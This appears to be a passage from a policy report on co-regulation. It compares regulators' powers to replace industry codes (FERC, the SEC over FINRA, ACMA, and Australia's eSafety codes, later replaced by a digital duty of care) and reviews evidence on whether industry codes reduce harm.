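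FERC commissioner John Norris cautioned against overreacting to a single incident at Metcalf and wanted equal attention to cyberattacks, solar storms and natural disasters, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs NERC to Propose Mandatory Reliability Standards Regarding Physical Security Risks*. His concern was reasonable, because a regulator that can act on anything may act on whatever has been in the news. But FERC also used the power for risks other than physical attacks. It had ordered NERC to write standards on solar storms in 2013, and in 2016 it ordered one on the security of companies' software and equipment suppliers.

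### Amending the rules of American stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Under US law it is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), and almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to it. It grew out of the dealers' association whose inspections Braithwaite compared with the government's in 1982. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA under section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act. Some proposals for regulating AI would copy this arrangement.

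FINRA must submit any change in its rules to the SEC, which publishes the proposal for comment and must approve it if it is consistent with the Act. Within 45 days of publication, or 90 if it extends the deadline, the SEC must approve the change, reject it or open formal proceedings. Proceedings must end within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If the SEC misses a deadline, the law treats the change as approved. Delay therefore favours FINRA, whereas in Australia it favours whichever side prefers the old code. Some changes, such as those to fees, take effect as soon as FINRA submits them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

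The SEC can also act without a proposal. Under section 19(c), it may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" an SRO's rules when it considers this necessary or appropriate to ensure that the SRO is run fairly, to make its rules conform to the Act, or otherwise to further the Act's purposes. Clearing agencies, which settle trades, are exempt. The SEC must publish the new wording with its reasons and hear written and oral comments. Once the SEC adopts the change, it becomes part of the SRO's rules, and the SRO must enforce the new rules against its members even if it opposed them.

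This is the strongest of the three remedies on paper, but it has legal limits. In 1988 the SEC used section 19(c) to change the listing rules of the stock exchanges and FINRA's predecessor, the NASD. The change barred them from listing companies that took away existing shareholders' voting power, for example by issuing a new class of shares with extra votes. The Business Roundtable, an association of company chief executives, sued, and in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990) a federal appeals court struck the rule down. Section 19(c) refers broadly to the purposes of the Act, but the court found that Congress had not given the SEC authority over how companies distribute voting power among shareholders, a matter the Act left to others.

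The SEC has seldom used the power. It numbered its rules under section 19(c) in sequence, and the last, 19c-5, dates from 1989. It can more easily get what it wants by writing rules that bind brokers directly, telling FINRA's staff which changes it wants, or sanctioning an SRO that fails to do its job. In 1996, for instance, it censured the NASD for poor policing of dealers who had kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide. The NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on supervision. That case began with an investigation of the NASD itself rather than one of its members.

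### One company's breach, or a fault in the code

Like the two pyramids, the statutes separate acting against one company from changing the rules for all companies. Under them, a regulator needs evidence of a breach to sanction a company, but it must judge a rule inadequate before changing it.

Early 2026 provides examples of both. According to ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026), the regulator warned Skymesh on 24 February for breaking rules on complaint records 20 times between July 2022 and October 2024. On 12 February it had ordered another provider, Best Telecom, to refund a customer, as the industry ombudsman had decided, and to train its staff in handling complaints. Neither case changed what other companies had to do, unlike the decision on the consumer code in the same quarter. Action against a single firm can also be slow, as the warning to Skymesh came sixteen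 months after its last breach.

The American laws contain the same division. Under section 215, FERC can order a company to comply with a standard, and penalise it, on its own motion. It can act after a breach or when a company "is about to" commit one, whether or not NERC has acted. FERC can also review any penalty that NERC imposes. The SEC may investigate a broker for breaking FINRA's rules, and may review FINRA's disciplinary decisions even if the broker does not appeal. These powers matter because an industry body may be soft on its own members, and a regulator that could only change rules could not correct that.

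A series of investigations can also provide evidence about a code, but that evidence needs careful interpretation. If ten companies break the same clause, the clause may be badly written, or companies may have learned that nobody enforces it. Replacing the code fixes only the first problem. Before 2026, ACMA could not penalise a first breach, which might have made some parts of the code look worse than they were.

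The table leaves investigations out and covers only powers to change the rules.

| Power | Ground | Who decides that it exists | What follows | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACMA replaces a code (sections 123 to 126) | No acceptable code after a request, no industry body, or a deficient code | ACMA | ACMA writes a binding standard | At least 120 days after a request, or 30 after a notice of deficiency |
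| Minister directs ACMA (section 125AA) | The minister wants a standard; no code has to fail | The minister | ACMA must write the standard | Less than seven months for financial hardship |
| FERC orders a standard (section 215) | FERC considers it appropriate | FERC | NERC drafts; FERC approves the draft or sends it back | FERC sets the deadline; 258 days from order to approval in 2014 |
| SEC amends rules (section 19(c)) | SEC considers it necessary or appropriate under the Act | SEC | SEC changes the SRO's text itself | No deadline, but written and oral comments come first |

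### Do open powers deter better than fixed triggers?

The usual argument for wide discretion is that an industry that knows what will trigger intervention can stop just short of it. If the regulator must act after three serious incidents, the industry can have two without triggering intervention. An industry that doesn't know where the line is may stay well short of it, as Lyon and Maxwell thought some companies had done with greenhouse gases. Discretion also lets the regulator act on dangers that the drafters of a law did not foresee. For example, a list of triggers written in 2005 might not have included rifle fire at a substation.

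The objection is that a regulator with a free choice can choose to do nothing, and the industry may anticipate this. Suppose again, as in the previous section's example, that a government standard would have a strictness of 10, that an attempt to impose one succeeds with probability 0.6, and that the regulator finds an attempt as burdensome as losing k points of strictness. An industry that moves first must then offer a code of strictness 10 − k/0.6 to keep the regulator from attempting a standard. When the regulator has staff to spare and k is 1, the industry must offer about 8.3. When the regulator is overstretched and k is 4, about 3.3 is enough. If both situations are equally common, the codes average about 5.8.

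Now suppose the law requires the regulator to try to replace any code weaker than 6.7. The industry will then offer 6.7 whether or not the regulator is busy. That is 1.6 points weaker than the code under discretion when the regulator has time, but 3.4 points stronger when it is busy, so the public does better on average. This result depends on the numbers, and a less variable regulator would reverse it. If k stayed at 1, for example, discretion would always produce a code of 8.3.

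The example also makes the trigger look easier to write than it is, since nobody can measure a code's strictness on a scale of ten. Laws have to use something observable instead, such as a missed deadline or the absence of an industry body. Section 123 of the Australian Act partly works this way, but an industry can meet the deadline with a weak code. ACMA then has to use its judgement to refuse to register the code. Section 125 depends almost entirely on ACMA's judgement, despite its waiting periods.

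Australia provides fairly good evidence that a regulator may not use its discretion. In April 2026, the University of Technology Sydney noted that a communications department paper had proposed moving the consumer rules from the industry code to ACMA six years earlier (UTS, 2026). ACCAN blamed "feet dragging by industry and the regulator" for how long the new code took. But ACMA finished the financial hardship standard in under seven months after the minister ordered it. The comparison is imperfect, because that standard covered a narrower subject than the whole consumer code, and ministers probably give such orders when the political case is already strong. Still, drafting alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the decision to start drafting took years.

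A power that a regulator rarely uses may still be effective if the industry gives way whenever the regulator raises a concern. That could explain why the SEC has gone so long without using section 19(c), since FINRA can submit the change the SEC wants before the SEC has to impose it. It doesn't explain the Australian case, where the industry submitted a code that ACMA couldn't accept, even after ACMA had given extensive feedback on the draft. Either the companies doubted that ACMA would impose a standard, or they preferred its standard to the code it wanted them to write.

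FERC has the weakest remedy of the three regulators but has kept using it, probably because doing so takes little effort. An order to NERC takes much less of FERC's time than drafting an engineering standard would, so k is small. The SEC has to draft the wording, defend it in hearings and perhaps in court, and then rely on an unwilling SRO to enforce it. Another possible explanation is that FERC needs its power more, because it can't write reliability standards by any other route, while the SEC can regulate brokers directly. Both explanations may be true. In either case, the strength of a regulator's legal power is a poor guide to how often it will intervene, and legislators who want a credible threat should probably care as much about making the power easy to use as about making it strong.

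A law could also require the regulator to reach a decision without dictating what it decides. Section 19 does this for proposals from FINRA, which the SEC must answer by a certain date or lose its chance to decide. None of the three laws puts a similar deadline on the regulator's own-motion power. In Australia, requiring ACMA to decide within, say, 60 days of the end of a repair notice would have brought the decision on the consumer code forward by a couple of months, but it would not have shortened the years before the notice. To do that, the law would have to make ACMA review each code at fixed intervals and publish its reasons for leaving a code in place, which would at least force a reluctant regulator to defend its inaction in public.

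## What happened when Australia let the online industry draft its codes?

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 gave internet companies the first chance to write rules on illegal and age-restricted material, and let a regulator write the rules if the companies' drafts fell short. The Act came into force on 23 January 2022. The last of its codes took effect in March 2026, and that November Parliament voted to replace them all. The regulator published dates for nearly every step, so the scheme's delays and shortcomings are fairly easy to identify.

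The regulator is the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, whose office is called eSafety. Australia created the post in 2015 to deal with the bullying of children online and extended its remit to adults in 2017. Much of eSafety's work is getting companies to take down particular posts and images after a complaint. The codes were instead meant to make companies run their services so that less of the worst material would appear.

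### How the Act divided the work

The Act split the industry into eight sections. Six are social media, search engines, app stores, hosting companies, internet providers, and the makers and sellers of equipment. The other two are "relevant electronic services", which include instant messaging, dating sites and online games, and "designated internet services", which include websites, apps and file storage. The Act also sorted material into classes borrowed from Australia's scheme for rating films and games. Class 1 includes child sexual abuse and pro-terror material, and class 2 includes pornography unsuitable for children.

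eSafety says it first had to ask industry bodies to draft the codes. The Commissioner could register a code if she was satisfied that it provided "appropriate community safeguards", which is also the test in telecommunications. Registration made the code enforceable. She could write a standard herself only if a draft failed the test.

Because eSafety had started with a formal request for codes, its refusal of a draft led straight to a standard, unlike ACMA's refusal in telecommunications. On paper, this let eSafety make a more immediate threat.

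Parliament could disallow a standard but not a code. Rules drafted by companies therefore faced less scrutiny from elected politicians than rules drafted by a public official, although breaching either carried the same fines.

In addition to the codes, the government set out what it wanted companies to do in the Basic Online Safety Expectations. Companies could not be fined for falling short of these expectations, but eSafety could require them to report on what they were doing, and could seek a fine if they did not answer properly.

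### The first codes

In September 2021, before the Act began, eSafety published a paper with 11 policy positions on what the codes should contain and how the industry should develop them. It preferred codes that set outcomes and left the methods to companies. According to eSafety's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes*, the office asked six industry associations for codes on the worst material on 11 April 2022. The associations met the deadline of 18 November, which eSafety had extended from 9 September.

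Twelve weeks later, on 9 February 2023, the Commissioner told the industry that the drafts did not provide appropriate safeguards and would probably fail. The industry resubmitted all eight on 31 March. She accepted five, covering social media, internet providers, equipment, app stores and hosting.

On 31 May the eSafety Commissioner rejected the codes for designated internet services, which include storage services such as Apple iCloud and Microsoft OneDrive, and for relevant electronic services. eSafety said both codes lacked appropriate community safeguards. Agreement may have been harder to reach because people use some of these services to store files and send messages privately. Detecting illegal material there means examining what people have not published, and Australia was already arguing about how to do this with end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company carrying a message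 from reading it.

The draft of the eighth code, for search engines, did not adequately cover the generative AI that companies were adding to them. On 1 June, the Commissioner put off her decision and asked for a new version. The associations submitted one on 14 August, and she decided to register it on 7 September.

The redraft took about ten weeks and the decision three, which was quick. The Commissioner had asked for something specific, and the associations had just seen her refuse two drafts, so they had good reason to believe she would refuse a third. The industry may also have cared less about the details of AI search, which was new, than about private messages and files. Still, the episode suggests that an industry can draft quickly when it faces a clear demand and a believable threat.

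The two standards took much longer. eSafety published drafts for a 31-day consultation that ended on 21 December 2023 and registered the final versions on 21 June 2024. They took effect six months later.

### The age-restricted codes and AI chatbots

On 1 July 2024, ten days after registering the standards, eSafety asked the industry for a second set of codes. These were to cover children's exposure to pornography, high-impact violence, and material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

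Again the first drafts disappointed the regulator. They were due on 19 December 2024, but eSafety (2025) reported that the Commissioner granted several extensions at the industry's request, partly so that the drafters could consider Australia's new minimum age for social media. The drafts arrived in February and March 2025. In April she wrote that none of them met the required protections and set 20 May as the final date for better ones. She eventually registered all nine. (There were nine codes for eight sections because social media had separate codes for its core features and its messaging features.)

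The search engine code in this set, for example, included age checks for account holders and safety messages for people who searched for methods of suicide or self-harm. The other codes covered other services through which a child might reach such material, from app stores to messaging. According to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*, three of the nine codes took effect on 27 December 2025 and the other six on 9 March 2026.

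AI chatbots had no section of their own. Mondaq's *Digital Duty Of Care* (2026), a legal commentary, notes that the codes and standards already covered some aspects of AI services, generally by treating them as designated internet services. The age-restricted code for that section began in March 2026, so it probably applied to many chatbots. It would have governed what a chatbot could show a child, such as sexual material or encouragement to self-harm. It would not have covered dangers outside the listed classes of material, however serious.

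Over both rounds, the industry produced 17 codes and the Commissioner registered 15. In each round she first told the industry its drafts were inadequate. The bargaining models would predict roughly this if an industry first offers less than it is willing to accept and improves its offer when the regulator holds out. The Commissioner may also have used her first reply to ask for more than the test strictly required. In either case, most of the improvement came without her imposing a standard.

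### How long it took to get binding rules

The table shows the rounded number of months from eSafety's formal request to the day companies had to comply. The dates come from eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* and eSafety's account of the later codes.

| Rules | Request | Registration | Binding from | Months from request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five codes on the worst material | 11 April 2022 | 16 June 2023 | 16 December 2023 | 20 |
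| Search engine code on the same material | 11 April 2022 | 12 September 2023 | 12 March 2024 | 23 |
| Two regulator-made standards | 11 April 2022 | 21 June 2024 | 22 December 2024 | 32 |
| Three age-restricted codes | 1 July 2024 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 18 |
| Six age-restricted codes | 1 July 2024 | 9 September 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 20 |

Each figure includes six months for companies to prepare after registration, which any new rule might need. The rest is time for drafting, consultation and assessment.

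The industry took almost 12 months to produce eight codes ready to resubmit, and five were good enough. The regulator, eSafety, then took almost 13 months to produce two standards. It had the harder subjects and was also dealing with the search code and supervising the new codes, but these figures give little support to the idea that a regulator writes rules much faster than an industry.

The refusals caused delay mainly because eSafety began drafting its standards only after the industry had drafted its codes. If eSafety had started on the two standards in April 2022 and worked at the pace it later managed, companies would have had to comply by about the beginning of November 2023, almost 14 months earlier than they did. If eSafety had also written the rules covered by the five accepted codes, the same pace would have saved only about six weeks, and probably nothing if it had been writing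 eight sets of rules at once.

eSafety also handled the two classes of material in sequence. It did not request the age-restricted codes until more than two years after its first request. A child looking at pornography online therefore got no protection from a binding code until almost four years after the Act began, and most of the relevant codes came later still. Only part of that delay came from the industry.

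### Enforcement

On 30 July 2026, AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner takes Telegram to court over pro-terror material* reported that eSafety had started proceedings against Telegram under the standard for relevant electronic services. The regulator alleged that Telegram had failed to detect and remove known terrorist material, including video of the 2019 Christchurch mosque attack and the 2022 Buffalo shooting. The maximum penalty was A$54.6 million. Telegram had more than a billion users worldwide and about 1.5 million visits a month from Australians.

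eSafety's case against Telegram tested the standard that the Commissioner had written after refusing the industry's draft. It came 19 months after the standard took effect and more than four years after eSafety first asked for a code. The case was still at an early stage in November 2026, when the Federal Court allowed some people to use pseudonyms and banned publication of their identities for ten years, according to *Federal Court grants pseudonym orders in eSafety case against Telegram* (Carolino, 2026). Parliament voted to replace the standard a week later.

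An earlier case suggests how long such litigation can last. In February 2023, eSafety demanded that Twitter explain how it was tackling child sexual abuse material. The company, by then part of Elon Musk's X Corp, gave incomplete answers and argued in court that it did not have to respond. It lost in October 2024. In May 2026, a court ordered it to pay A$650,000, as The Straits Times' *Australian court upholds $591,000 fine against Elon Musk’s X* reported (the headline is in Singapore dollars). The case did not involve an industry code. The judge said a penalty near the maximum was necessary so that it would not be "simply a cost of doing business", but the sum was still tiny for a company of that size.

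X won a more important case in August 2026. X belonged to the social media section, whose code eSafety had accepted in 2023. But X also offered direct messages and encrypted chat, so eSafety argued that it was also a relevant electronic service, which would have brought it under eSafety's own standard. In *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2026), Justice Elizabeth Raper had to decide whether one service could belong to both sections.

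The judge ruled that the standard did not apply to X. *Australian court rules X not subject to online-safety standard* (Maguire and Sinha, 2026) reports that she read the Act as creating "siloed" categories. The standard remained valid for other companies, and X still had to obey the social media code. Caldron Pool's *X Wins Major Court Victory Against Australia’s eSafety Commissioner*, an article hostile to the regulator, quotes her objection that eSafety's reading would "effectively bypass the consultative industry-led model".

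The ruling gave companies under an accepted code some protection if the regulator later changed its mind. If eSafety came to believe that the social media code was too weak on private messages, it would have to deal with that code itself rather than apply a standard for a different section of the industry. This is reasonable, because promising an industry the first chance to draft would mean little without some limit of this kind. But the boundaries between sections came from a list of services in a statute, and companies had long since combined several of those services in a single app.

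### Rickard's review

The government appointed Delia Rickard, a former deputy chair of Australia's competition and consumer regulator, to review the Act. She held 72 meetings, 18 of them with industry, and received more than 2,200 responses, most of them from an organised free-speech campaign. In *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (Rickard, 2024), she recommended replacing the existing approach with a duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm.

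Rickard objected mainly that codes and standards under the Act could deal only with illegal or restricted material, as defined by the film-rating scheme. Much online harm involves no such material. A stranger may contact a child, a group may gang up on one person, or a recommendation system may show a teenager hundreds of posts about dieting, each acceptable by itself. Rickard reported that the phrase she heard most often in her consultations was "whack a mole", meaning that eSafety removed harmful posts while others kept appearing.

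Reset.Tech Australia, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, made a similar argument in its submission to her. It wrote that platforms are not neutral carriers, because the way they arrange choices affects what people see, whether or not they intend it. It also criticised Britain's Online Safety Act, which imposes several separate duties, saying it was unclear how such a law would deal with designs that deceive users or keep children online for longer, since those harms are not tied to any particular kind of content. This is a good argument against rules that begin with a list of prohibited material, but it applies equally to a list written by a regulator.

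Rickard also proposed that the regulator "hold the pen" on the codes instead of industry, with public consultation and a power for Parliament to disallow the result. She expected this to be quicker and to save industry associations much work. The regulator could write a code whenever it found a poor industry practice or the industry asked for one, but it would not need a code before taking a company to court, because the duty would apply from the start.

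A code would also not create a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for a firm that follows it. Rickard explained that someone will usually find a better way to protect people before the code comes up for review, and she did not want to give companies a reason to ignore that improvement. If a company feared that a better method would break the code, the regulator could approve the change. She acknowledged a risk that codes would multiply until nobody could keep them up to date.

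Her expectation that the regulator would be quicker is the weakest part of the case. She herself noted that Britain's regulator was drafting detailed codes under its new law, which had added significant time. eSafety had taken over a year to write its two standards. The stronger argument is that under a general duty, a slow code delays only the details.

Timing also limits what her review can show about the codes. The first five took effect less than a month after the government announced the review, and had been in force for about ten months when she finished it in October 2024. The two standards had not yet begun, and the age-restricted codes did not exist. She could judge the Act's coverage, procedure and penalties from the documents, but she had seen little of how companies behaved under the rules. She also proposed keeping parts of the rules. For example, the standards required companies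 to reassess risks before significant changes to a service, and she recommended a similar requirement for the new duty.

The highest penalty at the time of her report was A$782,500. She recommended a maximum of A$50 million or 5 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

The official impact analysis, *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (Office of Impact Analysis, 2026), lists "moving beyond a burdensome and complicated co-regulatory code-making framework" among the benefits that Rickard identified. In her own section on codes, Rickard uses milder language and discusses efficiency and the demands on industry associations. The government used her review in place of a separate analysis, and the office checked only whether it was relevant and covered the required questions, not its quality. The phrase is therefore better evidence of what the government thought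 about the scheme than of how burdensome it was. The communications department estimated that the reforms would cost Australian businesses an extra A$1.4 million a year on average, which seems very low for a law covering almost every kind of online service.

### The industry's defence

The associations could point to their record. When the Commissioner accepted the first five codes, Communications Alliance (2023) said her decision recognised the "substantial safeguards" they provided. This is a fair reading of the law, because she could not have registered the codes without such safeguards. In all, she accepted 15 codes, and the industry rewrote one within weeks to deal with generative AI. The government's 2026 bill was the first to give AI services their own category.

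Codes can also tell a company what it has to do. When Parliament passed the replacement law, DIGI, an association of internet companies that had helped draft the codes, complained that the law was too vague and left businesses unsure how to comply. Daily Maverick reported that some industry groups warned that companies might remove too much lawful content to avoid punishment. The concern is reasonable, because a company that faces an enormous fine for leaving a post up and no fine for taking it down will tend to take it down. A precise rule reduces that pressure by showing where the duty ends.

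A code written by the regulator can be precise too, and Rickard's proposal allowed for one. But without a safe harbour, a company could follow it exactly and still break the general duty. She accepted this on the grounds that companies know more about their own systems than the regulator does, and should have to use that knowledge when a code is out of date.

DIGI did not show that industry drafting was necessary for clarity. It had a better argument about who decides what counts as harmful. Most of the companies opposed the bill because it gave officials some discretion over that decision. Under the old Act, officials judged a code's safeguards, but the code could cover only material in the listed classes.

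### How the scheme ended

The government took about a year and a half to answer Rickard's report. The Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) dates the response to 14 April 2026, five weeks after the last codes took effect. On 8 September the government published a draft bill, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, and gave the public two weeks to comment, a process DIGI called rushed.

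The House of Representatives passed the bill in October by 96 votes to 38. A parliamentary committee reported on 20 November, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). On 25 November the Senate passed an amended version by 36 votes to 23, and the House accepted it the same day by 97 to 43. The counts are from Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* (2026). The governing Labor Party needed the support of the Greens, who obtained a right for individuals to sue companies and a maximum fine of 5 per cent of worldwide turnover. The September draft had capped companies' fines at a fixed A$109.2 million. Under the final law, the percentage applies to companies with turnover above about A$2.2 billion.

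The law covers AI chatbots as well as social media, games and apps. Goel (2026), in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*, reports that companies must send the regulator a risk assessment at least once a year and notify it before significant changes that could create new risks. The industry has lost its collective right to draft codes, but each company still chooses many of its own safeguards, as in management-based regulation.

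The draft bill kept the existing codes and standards in force for 12 months after Royal Assent, and the press reported that the new duty would begin in a year. If that timing holds, the last six age-restricted codes, which took about 20 months to make, will have been in force for about as long when they end.

### Which part failed?

Low penalties are the easiest reason for abandoning codes to rule out, because Parliament could raise them without changing who drafted the rules. It had done so by the middle of 2025, when the maximum fine for breaking a code or standard was A$49.5 million, about 63 times the figure in Rickard's report. That was still small for the largest companies, but Parliament could have tied the maximum to turnover and kept the codes.

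The slow procedure did more damage, particularly where the industry's draft failed and the regulator had to start again. A law could reduce this delay by letting the regulator prepare its own text while the industry drafts. That would take more staff and might waste some of their work, but it would make the threat of a standard more believable.

The main failure seems to have been the codes' narrow subject matter, which Parliament set. The Act limited codes to certain classes of material, so even perfect codes could not have dealt with addictive design or recommendation systems in general. The regulator's power to step in had the same limit. If it had replaced every code with a standard of its own, the rules might have been stricter, but they still would not have covered harms outside those classes.

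This leaves open whether the industry could have drafted good rules on the wider subject. Co-regulation is well suited to child abuse and terrorist material, since few large companies want to be known for hosting it and removing it loses them little business. Recommendation systems, however, make money for the companies by keeping people online and looking at advertisements. The industry's first drafts fell short even on the easier subject, so it would probably have resisted rules on recommendation systems much harder.

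## Do codes backed by public power reduce harm?

The drafts and deadlines of Australia's online codes are well documented, but there is little evidence about whether the codes reduced harm, such as children's exposure to pornography. Researchers have measured harm better in other industries. Pollution is the easiest to measure, because American factories have had to report their toxic releases every year since 1987. None of the main studies compares the same code with and without a regulator behind it, so most of the evidence comes from comparing schemes that have little public power behind them with schemes that have more.

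### Codes without sanctions

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, then the main American trade body for chemical companies, started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

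Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required each company to keep reducing its waste but did not specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but after a decade it had not expelled any for this.

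King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants at about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

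Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but improvement sped up after 1990 only among companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen", because a company with a poor record could point to the codes after an accident or in a lawsuit, and outsiders could not easily tell it from a careful one.

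The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that test had little statistical power because it depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

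King and Lenox measured only emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) later studied accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, and estimated that Responsible Care reduced their likelihood at members' plants by more than two-thirds. In another paper, they found that members' toxic emissions rose by about 16 per cent relative to those of comparable plants. One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas its neighbours suffer most of the harm from its fumes. If so, a code without sanctions can help companies do things that are already in their interest, such as preventing fires, but does much less when the benefits go mostly to others.

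In 2002 a chemical industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, for *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that a new management system had replaced the programme's codes and that outside parties would verify a mandatory security programme. King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and usually on impartial checks.

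England's government-backed Public Health Responsibility Deal, launched in 2011, invited companies and other organisations to make pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. The health secretary, Andrew Lansley, promised "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* calls the deal co-regulatory, but no public body could enforce a pledge, so it was closer to self-regulation with ministers involved. Six health organisations refused to sign the alcohol part, partly because it was unclear what would happen to companies that broke their pledges.

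*The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) summarises an independent evaluation of the deal. Of the 21 people on the group that oversaw it, 16 came from industry. Most pledges involved giving people information, which has little effect on what they eat or drink, and the food pledges left out stronger measures such as higher prices and limits on marketing. From the companies' plans, the evaluators judged that the deal had prompted 26 per cent of the actions on food, 15 per cent on physical activity, 11 per cent on alcohol and 7 per cent on health at work. Companies had apparently been doing the rest already, or had planned to.

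These shares are judgements about documents, and a company might have dropped a planned action without the deal. The evaluators also had no baseline and no similar country without the deal, so they could not measure its effect on health directly.

Salt is the exception, because England had a programme before the deal. From 2003 the Food Standards Agency, a public body, aimed to cut salt intake. It set targets for 85 types of food, tracked the salt in products and tested people's urine in national surveys. According to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*, salt in breakfast cereals fell by 57 per cent between 2004 and 2011. *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake* (Laverty et al., 2019) found that men's daily intake fell by 0.20 grams a year before the deal and 0.11 grams a year after it. Some slowing was likely anyway,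 since manufacturers would have made the easiest cuts first. Still, this is the best evidence that the change of scheme did harm. Both schemes were voluntary and carried no fines, so what changed was mainly who set and monitored the targets.

### Plans that the law requires

Around 1990, fourteen American states passed laws requiring factories that used toxic chemicals to study their own production and plan how to pollute less. This was management-based regulation, like the oil-spill plans. In Massachusetts, for example, a certified planner had to approve each plan, but the company did not have to carry it out.

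Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used these laws as a natural experiment. She compared changes in releases at plants in the 14 states with changes at plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. A plant could not choose whether the law applied to it, short of moving or using less of a listed chemical, so she largely avoided the self-selection problem in research on voluntary codes. Plants under the laws cut their releases by roughly 30 per cent more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. The extra reductions lasted about six years after a state passed its law and then faded.

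This is a large effect for a law that mostly required paperwork. The most likely explanation is that many plants had never looked for cheap ways to pollute less until they had to plan. That would also explain why the effect faded, since a company can find its cheapest improvements only once.

States, not plants, chose the laws, and a state whose voters cared about pollution might have passed a planning law and also put pressure on its factories in other ways. The companies also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower the releases that plants report, depending on whether the regulator can check the figures. A plant that fell below the reporting threshold also dropped out of the data, even if it still polluted.

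Bennear's result is only partly encouraging for laws that require AI developers to write safety frameworks. A factory manager who looks for waste may find a change that saves money, but a developer may find dangerous capabilities that give it reason to delay a profitable model. A duty to plan doesn't give the developer any reason to accept that delay.

### Promises and inspectors

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies' commitments to regulate themselves led to better compliance. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for a company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly and fixes it. Short and Toffel treated such a report as a public commitment to self-regulation. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act.

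Companies were more likely to keep their promise when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a history of breaking the rules. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

The result about explicit threats may still be consistent with the bargaining models, in which a stronger threat makes an industry accept a stricter code. The models concern what an industry will sign, whereas Short and Toffel measured what individual companies did afterwards. Glachant warned that a company that expects a crackdown may promise whatever will postpone it. Regular inspections make it harder for the company to then do nothing. A regulator could therefore need a credible threat to get a good code, then regular inspections to get companies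 to follow it.

The main weakness is again that companies volunteered. A plant that reports its own violation may have just hired a better manager, who would have improved compliance even without the promise. Regulators also don't choose which plants to inspect at random. They may focus on an industry when it is also facing lawsuits or bad publicity, either of which might also make companies behave better.

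Research on another programme supports the view that voluntary programmes can depend on outside enforcement, because companies join partly to avoid government action. Innes and Sam studied the 33/50 programme, in which companies agreed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals. They found signs that companies joined to reduce the attention of enforcement officials, discourage boycotts and head off new rules, but no sign that they joined to attract customers who cared about the environment.

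### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other companies spend about two weeks at each plant roughly every two years, and INPO then gives the plant a grade. It does not publish the grades, but has read them out at meetings of the companies' chief executives. The grades also affect what a company pays for insurance.

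The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants, inspects them separately and can close them. Joseph Rees, whose *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard history of INPO, called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a good example of how INPO, the industry's own inspectorate, and the NRC, the public regulator, worked together. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its recovery plans were inadequate, and the top executives left. INPO understood the problem earlier and in more detail than the NRC, but the company acted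 on INPO's advice only after the NRC had stopped it from selling the plant's electricity.

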